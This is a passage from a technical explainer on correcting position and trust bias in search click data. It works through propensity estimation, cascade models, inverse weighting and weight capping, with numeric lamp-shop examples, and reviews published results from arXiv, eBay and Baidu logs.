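with a_k = p_k × (u_k − v_k) and b_k = p_k × v_k. An irrelevant item at rank k gets clicks at the rate b_k, and a relevant one at the rate a_k + b_k. Oosterhuis (2023), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback*, takes this as the general model, since setting every b_k to zero gives the position-based model.

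Suppose all users look at rank 1, where they click 95% of relevant items and 30% of irrelevant ones. Suppose also that half of them look at rank 5, where they click 90% of the relevant items they see and 10% of the irrelevant ones. Then a = 0.65 and b = 0.30 at rank 1, and a = 0.40 and b = 0.05 at rank 5.

| r | CTR at rank 1 | CTR at rank 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
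| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

No single ratio describes the move from rank 1 to rank 5, because b_k/a_k would have to be the same at both ranks, and it is 0.46 at rank 1 and 0.125 at rank 5. A randomised experiment would still produce a ratio, but its value would depend on which items the shop included.

For the same reason, no set of weights can correct the clicks. Dividing the CTR at rank 5 by 0.47 gives the correct top-rank CTR of 0.95 for a relevant item, but gives 0.11 instead of 0.30 for an irrelevant one. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke prove that inverse propensity weighting can't remove trust bias in general. They instead subtract b_k from the click and then divide by a_k.

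An analyst can look for this pattern by plotting each group of items' CTR at rank 5 against its CTR at rank 1. The position-based model predicts a straight line through the origin. The trust model also predicts a straight line, with slope a_5/a_1, but it can miss the origin. In the example the line is

CTR at rank 5 = 0.615 × CTR at rank 1 − 0.135

so items with a CTR of 0.30 at rank 1 fall to 0.05. Plotting groups of items, formed without using these clicks, is safer than plotting single items, because chance variation in the CTRs at rank 1 makes the line too flat and can create an intercept where there is none.

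### Estimating the two numbers

Randomly shuffling results is enough to estimate the position-based model but not this one. A shuffle gives one average CTR per rank, which equals a_k × R + b_k, where R is the mean relevance of the shuffled items. We can't tell from that average alone how much of it is b_k.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore extended the regression-based expectation-maximisation described earlier. In the ordinary version, a click proves that the item was relevant to the user. In the trust version, the expectation step calculates the probability that a click came from a user for whom the item was relevant:

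u_k × r / [ u_k × r + v_k × (1 − r) ]

For an item with r = 0.5 in the example, the probability that a clicked item is relevant is 0.76 at rank 1 and 0.90 at rank 5, so a click at the top is weaker evidence of relevance. For an impression without a click, the expectation step divides the probability among three cases: the user did not look, looked and passed over a relevant item, or looked and rejected an irrelevant one. The maximisation step then updates p_k as before, sets u_k to the estimated share of looks at relevant items that ended in a click, and sets v_k to the same share for irrelevant items. A regression on the items' features gives the new values of r.

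They fitted the model to one week of searches in May 2018 from Gmail, Google Drive and a group of especially active Gmail users, then tested it on the following week's searches. At all five ranks, users almost always clicked relevant results they had looked at. Users clicked irrelevant results at a much higher rate at the top than further down, and the difference was largest on Google Drive. On the test data, the trust model gave the recorded outcome of each impression a probability 1.1% to 1.7% higher, on average, than the position-based model did.

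The better fit is evidence that one number per rank is not enough, but it doesn't show that trust is the reason. These services allow only one click per search, so early stopping could produce the same pattern, and the comparison did not include a cascade model.

The model's separate estimates of examination and trust are less reliable than its fit to the clicks, because it has three numbers for each rank but click probabilities depend only on a_k and b_k. In the example, the values at rank 5 would be the same if 90% of users looked there and clicked half of the relevant items and 5.6% of the irrelevant ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that users look at lower ranks more often than the position-based model implies, but a click log can't confirm this because both explanations give the same likelihood.

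Even a_k and b_k depend on what counts as irrelevant. Suppose the items with r = 0 are relevant to one user in ten, and every other r rises in proportion to its distance from 1. The model then predicts the same clicks at rank 5 if a_5 changes from 0.40 to 0.444 and b_5 from 0.05 to 0.006, and similar changes work at every other rank. Items known to be irrelevant would resolve this ambiguity, because their CTR at each rank is b_k.

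Errors in these numbers cause errors in estimated relevance. If an analyst estimates b_1 at 0.20 instead of 0.30, subtracting it from the click-through ratio leaves 0.10 too much, and dividing by 0.65 makes every item at rank 1 seem about 0.15 more relevant than it is. Collecting more searches won't remove this error. Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov (2021), in *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, point out that estimating a_k and b_k accurately requires accurate relevances, which themselves require accurate values of a_k and b_k.

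They solve this by looking at the spread of CTRs among all items shown at the same rank. If every item is either relevant or irrelevant, those CTRs should form two clusters. In the example, the clusters would centre on 0.95 and 0.30 at rank 1, and on 0.45 and 0.05 at rank 5. An item with a CTR of 0.40 is then probably irrelevant if it was at rank 1 and probably relevant if it was at rank 5. The method fits two overlapping distributions at each rank and calculates the probability that an item belongs to the higher one. The lower centre estimates b_k, and the gap between the centres estimates a_k.

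Vardasbi and colleagues tested this method on simulated clicks, where it ranked items as well as the earlier correction or better and took far less time to train. The method needs distinct clusters of CTRs at each rank, and many searches for each query so that chance doesn't blur them. If a shop's lamps range smoothly from unappealing to excellent, the CTRs at each rank may form a single broad spread, and the two fitted distributions would then have no clear meaning.

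### When clicks depend on the items above

The trust model treats each item separately, so it can't explain why the check on the middle lamp would fail. Chapelle and Zhang found an example of such a failure in British searches for "myspace". The search engine usually put uk.myspace.com first, but www.myspace.com sometimes took its place, perhaps because of tests. The CTR of www.myspace.com was 0.97 at rank 1 and 0.11 at rank 2, below the British page.

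The ratio is 0.11, whereas on average in this log, a page's CTR at rank 2 was about half its CTR at rank 1. Doubling 0.11 gives a predicted CTR of 0.22 at rank 1. The additive position model predicted 0.21, less than a quarter of the actual CTR. Chapelle and Zhang's own model, in which satisfied users stop reading, predicted 0.95 because it accounted for the quality of the page above.

Chapelle and Zhang conclude that most users never looked at the second result. Under a strict cascade, about 89% of users would have to stop at the British page to produce this ratio. But the two pages were near-equivalents, so some users may have seen both links and needed only one. Either way, the average ratio for rank 2 is badly wrong for this query, and it may be too low for queries whose top result is poor. Such cases make up a large share of a log because searches for a particular site are often very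 common.

If users do behave like this, an analyst can estimate examination separately for each search from the clicks above the item. Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov (2020), in *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation for Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, derive formulas for three cascade models. In the simplest, which Guo and colleagues proposed, users return to the list with probability λ_i after a click at rank i. The probability that a user looked at a given rank is then the product of λ_i over all the clicked ranks above it. With λ_1 = 0.6 and λ_2 = 0.3, the examination probability at rank 3 is:

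| Clicks above rank 3 | Examination probability at rank 3 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Rank 1 only | 0.6 |
| Rank 2 only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.18 |

In a simplified version of Chapelle and Zhang's model, users keep reading until a result satisfies them, so the last click in a search marks how far the user read. Relevance can then be estimated just by counting. Suppose a lamp appears at rank 3 in 1,000 searches with at least one click, and the last click is above it in 600 of them. If the lamp gets 100 clicks in the other 400 searches, its estimated relevance is 100/400 = 0.25, not 100/1,000. Chapelle and Zhang found this version only slightly less accurate than the full model at predicting the CTR at rank 1.

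Correcting for a cascade also gives worse rankings when users don't follow one. Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov trained rankers on simulated clicks from cascade users and from position-based users, and in both cases the correction that matched the users' behaviour gave the better ranking. The cascade correction used the true values of λ here. With estimated values, it still did better than the position-based correction in most of the cascade simulations, but it did worse in one.

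Held-out clicks don't always identify the right model either. To compare the two corrections, the same researchers had to turn each ranker's scores into click probabilities. One standard conversion always favoured the cascade model, and another always favoured the position-based model. The comparison identified the right model in both cases only with a third conversion. Analysts who compare models this way should check that the winner doesn't change with the conversion.

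Chandar and Carterette (2018), in *Estimating Clickthrough Bias in the Cascade Model*, used shuffled searches to estimate a separate click rate for each combination of rank and relevance of the results above it. In their simulation of users who stop when satisfied, the resulting scores put ten rankers in almost the correct order, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Scores based on one number per rank stopped improving at a lower correlation, however many searches they added. When the simulated users responded only to rank, the more detailed method did as well as the simpler one. In practice, the detailed method needs much more data because it divides the log further for every combination of relevances above an item.

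### A separate curve for each kind of search

A less demanding extension gives each kind of query or user its own curve but still assumes that neighbouring results don't matter. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* tested this on arXiv's search engine between May and December 2018. The researchers called a query complex if it contained operators such as AND or OR, and simple otherwise. They randomly swapped the top result with a lower one in about 61,100 searches and estimated a curve for each type of query.

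The two curves differed substantially. The researchers suggest that people often use complex queries to look something up, so they find it in the first few results or rewrite the query, whereas people exploring a subject with simple queries read further down. Another possible explanation is that complex queries had better results near the top, which gave users a reason to stop. This fits the click rates in the swap experiment, where complex queries received 1.31 clicks per search and simple ones 0.42. The check on an unmoved item could help decide between these explanations, because changing the result above it leaves the type of query the same.

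With two types of query, an analyst can fit a separate curve for each. That becomes impractical with many characteristics, so the researchers extended the AllPairs method. One small neural network predicts the examination probability at each rank from the context, such as query length. Another predicts the average relevance of the items that moved between each pair of ranks. Given only whether each query was simple or complex, this method closely reproduced both experimental curves, with narrower intervals.

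Adding more information improved predictions on held-out searches. The test score, which works like a log-likelihood, rose from −13,926 with one curve to −12,307 with five groups of characteristics, a 12% improvement. Adding either the query's subject category or its length by itself produced most of that gain. This is weaker evidence than the two experimental curves, because a model can also improve its score by learning that some queries get more clicks at every rank, which leaves the relative propensities unchanged.

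In a simulation where examination varied with context, the average error in the relative propensities was 48% with a single curve and 17% with the networks. The error stopped falling at about 5,700 training queries. This is encouraging for smaller companies, although the simulated users' behavior depended on only ten characteristics, all of which were inputs to the model.

### Using a curve on a different page

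Relative propensities stay the same after a page change only if the change multiplies the chance of examination by the same factor at every rank. A change of colour might do that, but a change of layout rarely will. For example, a curve from a single-column list would be wrong for a grid like Viator's. In a carousel, the first item hidden behind the arrow may get far fewer looks than its visible neighbour, and where this drop occurs depends on the width of the screen. Feeds can also have drops where new items load, like the dips on eBay's app.

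Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, trained rankers on searches in Baidu's log that had a single click, grouped by the rank of that click. Clicks at ranks 1 and 4 produced better rankers than clicks at ranks 2 and 3. As an explanation, they suggest that a phone usually shows three results at once, so a user who scrolls to the fourth has probably rejected the first three, while a click on the second is little evidence that the user rejected the first. This is a conjecture, because they did not measure what was on users' screens.

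The same study found that clicks corrected only for position ranked results about as well as uncorrected clicks, judged by human ratings. A method that also used clicks elsewhere in the list did better, as did one that allowed for users clicking only one or two of many relevant results. These findings are consistent with clicks depending on the rest of the page, but they don't test the curve directly, because human ratings and clicks measure different things.

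Items outside the ranked list also affect clicks on results. Chapelle and Zhang found that results often got no clicks because users had clicked an advertisement or a spelling suggestion instead. They added an artificial result at the top of their model to represent everything above the list, and another at the bottom for links such as "next page". This brought the model's ranking closer to human ratings, raising its score from 0.748 to 0.765 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

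An AI-generated answer above the results could change the curve in several ways, and we can't tell which from a fall in clicks alone. Suppose that before a search engine adds such answers, items in random order have CTRs of 0.30 at rank 1 and 0.15 at rank 3. In each case below, the answer satisfies 40% of users before they reach the results.

| Effect of the answer | CTR at rank 1 | CTR at rank 3 | Ratio |
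|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Satisfies all kinds of users equally | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Also pushes rank 3 off the screen, halving the looks it gets | 0.18 | 0.045 | 0.25 |
| Satisfies mostly users who seldom read past the top result | 0.18 | 0.126 | 0.70 |

In the last case, half of users look at rank 3 with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.8, and the answer satisfies 80% of the first group and none of the second. The CTR at rank 1 falls by the same amount in all three cases, but the old curve remains correct in only one. Measuring the new curve requires clicks by rank, not just total clicks. A search engine could withhold the answer from a random share of searches, then swap results both in searches that show the answer and in those that don't. Comparing ordinary searches with and without an answer would be misleading, because the queries that get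 one aren't chosen at random.

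## Using the curve and judging whether correction helps

A company with a curve that fits its page can estimate how many clicks an item would have got at the top of the list. If users look at rank 5 a tenth as often as at rank 1, each click at rank 5 counts as ten clicks. This is inverse propensity weighting, and it works because examination cancels. Let c be 1 if an impression gets a click and 0 if it doesn't. Under the position-based model, the average value of c/p_k at rank k is

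E[c / p_k] = P(click) / p_k = (p_k × r) / p_k = r

The average of c/p_k over all of an item's impressions is therefore an unbiased estimate of its relevance, whatever ranks the item appeared at, as long as p_k is above zero at each of them. In practice the analyst knows only the ratio p_k/p_1. Dividing c by that ratio instead makes the average an estimate of p_1 × r, the CTR the item would have at rank 1.

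Take a lamp with a relevance of 0.3, and suppose everyone looks at rank 1 and a tenth of users look at rank 5.

| | Rank 1 | Rank 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Average number of clicks | 30 | 27 | 57 |
| Weighted clicks | 30 | 270 | 300 |

The lamp's raw CTR is 57/1,000 = 0.057. Its weighted CTR is 300/1,000 = 0.3, as it should be.

### Clicks over expected clicks

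Another way to correct the count, used earlier for the two equally good lamps, is to add up the lamp's clicks first and then divide by the number expected if every user who looked at it clicked. That number is 100 × 1 + 900 × 0.1 = 190. The lamp got 57 clicks, and 57/190 is also 0.3. Demsyn-Jones (2024), in *Position Bias in Features*, proves that both methods are unbiased when the curve is correct, and that they give identical results for an item that has appeared at only one rank.

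The methods react differently to luck. Suppose the lamp gets six more clicks than average.

| | Inverse weighting | Clicks over expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of clicks | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Six extra clicks at rank 1 | 0.306 | 0.332 |
| Six extra clicks at rank 5 | 0.360 | 0.332 |

Inverse weighting has a larger standard error in this example (0.051) than clicks over expected clicks (0.036) because it depends heavily on the few clicks at rank 5.

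The traditional version of this method uses the raw CTR at each rank instead of a position-bias curve, so it has the same error as the raw ratio.

### Training a ranker on weighted clicks

Corrected counts help only with items that already have clicks. To train a ranker that can also order new items, *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* applies the weights to individual clicks. For each candidate ranker, it takes the rank the candidate gives each clicked item, divides it by p_k for the rank where the click happened, and adds up the results. It then chooses the candidate with the lowest total.

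Suppose Lamp A always appears at rank 1 and has a relevance of 0.2, while Lamp B always appears at rank 5 and has a relevance of 0.3. In 1,000 searches, A gets 200 clicks and B gets 30.

| Candidate order | Total without weights | Total with weights |
|---|---|---|
| A first, B second | 200 × 1 + 30 × 2 = 260 | 200 × 1 + 300 × 2 = 800 |
| B first, A second | 30 × 1 + 200 × 2 = 430 | 300 × 1 + 200 × 2 = 700 |

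The weights would lead the shop to move up B, the better lamp, instead of keeping A on top. The calculation uses only clicked items, so the shop doesn't need to know whether users looked at the others. Queries don't have to repeat either. If users also click top results out of trust, weights alone are not enough, as explained earlier.

### What a wrong curve costs

If the true p at rank 5 is 0.1 and the analyst's estimate is 0.05, each click there counts as 20 clicks instead of 10. The next table shows the lamp's estimated relevance when it has 100 impressions at rank 1 and 900 at rank 5.

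| Estimate of p at rank 5 | Weight of a click | Inverse weighting | Clicks over expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 1 (no correction) | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Overestimating p and underestimating it do different kinds of harm. Setting p at 0.2 corrects for only part of the position bias, which is still better than no correction. Setting it at 0.05 overcorrects, so with inverse weighting the shop would rank this lamp above a better lamp with a relevance of 0.4 that had always been shown at rank 1.

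Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel found the same pattern when they trained rankers on simulated clicks with deliberately wrong curves. Curves that were too flat still gave much better rankings than no correction, but curves that were too steep could do harm.

The raw ratio usually makes the curve too steep. Demsyn-Jones simulated a search engine that ranked items by their past clicks, and compared several ways of correcting those clicks. Correcting with weights based on the raw CTR at each rank consistently led to fewer clicks in later searches than not correcting. Inverse weighting and clicks over expected clicks performed about equally well with the true curve, so an accurate curve mattered more than the choice between the two methods.

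### Low ranks and capped weights

Even a correct curve can give poor estimates, because clicks at low ranks are rare and have large weights. The variance of c/p_k for a single impression is

r/p_k − r²

For a lamp with a relevance of 0.3, the variance of the inverse-weighted click from one impression is 0.21 where p is 1, 2.91 where p is 0.1 and 29.91 where p is 0.01. In the earlier example, rank 5 accounts for 99% of the variance of the inverse-weighted estimate. The analyst would get a smaller standard error, 0.046 instead of 0.051, by discarding the 900 impressions at rank 5 and using only the 100 at rank 1.

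New items make the problem worse. Suppose a shop adds 1,000 poor lamps with a relevance of 0.05 and shows each of them once at rank 5. About five will get a click, and each of those will have an estimated relevance of 10, although relevance is a probability and can't exceed 1. If the shop sorted by this estimate, it would put those poor lamps at the top. Clicks over expected clicks gives the same result here, because each lamp has appeared at only one rank.

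The usual remedy is to cap the weights by replacing every p_k below some minimum with that minimum. A minimum of 0.2 limits each weight to 5. The cap makes the estimate for our lamp too low, at 0.165 on average, but less variable. The table shows the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and variability, for the same mix of ranks.

| Impressions | Error without a cap | Error with weights capped at 5 |
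|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The cap helps when data are scarce and hurts when they are plentiful, because more data reduces variance but not the bias the cap introduces. Oosterhuis thinks it is often worth accepting this bias to reduce variance, and notes that companies and researchers therefore often apply "unbiased" methods in a biased form.

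Averaging examination probabilities before dividing also reduces variance. Oosterhuis gives every click on an item the same weight, based on the average examination probability at the ranks where the ranker shows it. This amounts to dividing by expected clicks. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* averages across users in a similar way and proves that this gives lower variance than using a separate examination probability for each user's impressions.

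Oosterhuis also proposes a "doubly robust" method, which starts from a model's prediction of each item's relevance and uses the weighted clicks only to correct the prediction's errors. In tests that displayed five results, it needed fewer than a million logged interactions to match what inverse weighting achieved with a billion.

### Gains in simulation, on a live search engine and at eBay

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel first tested inverse weighting on simulated clicks, using Yahoo search results that human judges had rated. The simulated users looked at rank k with probability 1/k and clicked a tenth of the irrelevant results they saw, so about a third of all clicks were on irrelevant results. As the number of clicks grew, the corrected ranker came close to one trained directly on the judges' ratings. The uncorrected ranker hardly improved with more clicks and did better than the corrected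 one only when there were few, which fits the variance problem.

They then tried the method on a live search engine for scientific articles, using 21 days of ordinary clicks and a curve from the seven-day swap experiment described earlier. To compare two rankers, they merged their results into one list and checked which ranker's results users clicked more.

| Corrected ranker against | Wins | Losses | Ties |
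|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected ranker | 95 | 60 | 102 |
| The site's existing hand-tuned ranker | 87 | 48 | 83 |

If the corrected and uncorrected rankers were equally good, a gap this large would occur about 6 times in 1,000. The test is small, but its strength is that real users chose between the rankers and their choices were counted without using the curve. The lowest p was about 0.12, so no click had a weight above about eight.

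eBay's evidence comes from recorded clicks. Aslanyan and Porwal trained rankers on about 40,000 queries, with and without the curve they had estimated from listings that changed rank on their own. They could not simply check which ranker put clicked listings higher, because the test clicks had the same position bias as the training clicks, and this would have favoured a ranker that copied the old order. Weighting the test clicks would have assumed that the curve under test was correct.

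They therefore compared only listings that had appeared at the same rank for different queries. Since position affects all of these listings equally, a better ranker should give higher scores to the ones that users clicked. The table shows how much the correction improved the AUC, which measures how well scores separate clicked from unclicked listings.

| Rank of the test listings | Gain over no correction | Standard error |
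|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4.2% | 1.2 |
| 8 | 3.3% | 1.3 |
| 16 | 6.8% | 1.7 |
| 32 | 0.8% | 1.8 |

The gains are clear at every rank except 32. The curve also did better than one estimated by expectation-maximisation, but only by 0.6% to 1.2%, and only two of the six differences exceed two standard errors.

The design removes position bias from the test if the position-based model holds, but it doesn't test a ranking as shoppers would see it. It compares a lamp from one search with a phone from another, whereas shoppers choose among results for the same query. A ranker could improve at telling popular searches from unpopular ones without ordering the results on any page better.

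### The Baidu results

The largest public test has been less encouraging. The creators of the Baidu log compared four corrections and found that none clearly improved on uncorrected clicks. Hager and colleagues questioned that comparison because it used a ready-made curve from a software library instead of one estimated from Baidu's clicks, and because randomly ordering the judged results scored higher than any of its models.

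They started again by estimating the curve in four ways. Three methods, including AllPairs, compared the same result at different ranks. The fourth, regression-based expectation-maximisation, used the text of queries and results. All four gave broadly similar curves that fell steeply near the top. This is good evidence of position bias on Baidu. However, the results may have changed rank for reasons the log does not record, and this could have misled the methods in similar ways.

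Hager and colleagues then trained rankers with and without correction. To measure click prediction, they used the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower for better predictions. To measure ranking quality, they added up expert judges' ratings of the top ten results for 6,985 queries, giving less weight to lower ranks. These are the scores for rankers that used features from the team's own language model:

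| Training | Correction | Click prediction error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each result separately | None | 0.221 | 7.55 |
| Each result separately | Inverse weighting | 0.214 | 7.44 |
| Each result separately | Expectation-maximisation | 0.215 | 7.66 |
| Each result separately | Two-tower model | 0.213 | 7.64 |
| Whole lists | None | – | 7.84 |
| Whole lists | Inverse weighting | – | 7.89 |
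| Whole lists | Dual learning | – | 7.89 |

Every correction improved click prediction but changed the ranking scores by only about 0.1, up or down. Training on whole lists helped more than any correction, and another training method reached 8.23 without correction. When the team trained entire language models on clicks, correction changed the scores more but often lowered them. With whole-list training, inverse weighting lowered the score from 8.48 to 7.45.

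As in the Viator comparison, better click prediction need not mean better ranking, because a model can predict clicks partly from rank.

### Why the judges' scores barely moved

Hager and colleagues consider several explanations. They think Baidu probably does have position bias and the log can probably identify the curve, because their four estimates agreed. Users may behave in more complicated ways than the position-based model allows, but correcting for position alone still helped in earlier simulations of such users. Baidu's existing ranker may also have been so good that clicks could add little.

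Two other explanations concern the test. First, the rankers were trained on results that Baidu had placed in its top ten, while the judges also rated documents from much further down, many of them probably irrelevant. A ranker trained to choose among ten good pages may be poor at rejecting bad ones. Second, only 12.7% of the judged queries appeared in the training data.

Clicks and judges' ratings may also measure different things. A judge sees a query and a document and has to guess what the user wanted, while the user knows and may already have seen the obvious pages. BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by how well their words match the query, reached 9.54 without any training on clicks, well above every click-trained ranker, including those that had BM25 among their inputs. That result supports both this explanation and the mismatch in the data.

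Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*. They used logs from Baidu and TianGong-ST to train rankers on clicks and on relevance labels from a language model. Click-trained rankers did better on common queries and made more use of signs of a page's quality and authority. Label-trained rankers did better on less common queries and matched the meaning of a query to a document more accurately. Adding clearly irrelevant documents to the training data improved the click-trained rankers, as we would expect if a lack of bad examples had hurt their performance. The study compares sources of training data and does not isolate the effect of position correction, but its results make both explanations more plausible.

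### Newer tests on real logs

In their 2025 study that grouped Baidu searches by the rank of their single click, Yu and colleagues found that correcting only for position adds little, and that allowing for users who click only one or two of many relevant results helps more. They trained on 485,342 searches and tested against human ratings of 5,201 queries. A perfect score on the test was 1.

| Correction | Score for the top ten |
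|---|---|
| None | 0.4948 |
| Inverse weighting by position | 0.4925 |
| Dual learning | 0.4952 |
| For lists with many relevant results | 0.4990 |
| For position and for such lists | 0.5020 |

Correcting for position added 0.0004 by itself and 0.0030 when combined with the list correction. Position correction may therefore have some value on Baidu that other distortions in the clicks hide, although even the combined gain is small. BM25 scored 0.4769 in this test, below the uncorrected ranker, so its lead in the 2024 study does not hold for every choice of features and training method.

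Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2025) report a more favourable result in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias*. Their method predicts each result's old rank from its features, then adjusts the click model using the part of the rank it could not predict, so it needs no position-bias curve. It does require ranks to be harder to predict for some kinds of result than for others. They report that it produced better rankings than existing corrections on simulated clicks and on Baidu's log. In most of their experiments, however, they used human ratings to choose the settings for every method, which a company with only clicks could not do. The result is evidence that some correction can help on Baidu, but not that weighting by 1/p_k does.

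None of these Baidu tests showed the new rankings to users. A company that cares more about its users' choices than about judges' ratings can test the correction more directly by merging the corrected and uncorrected rankers' results in live searches, as the scientific search engine did.
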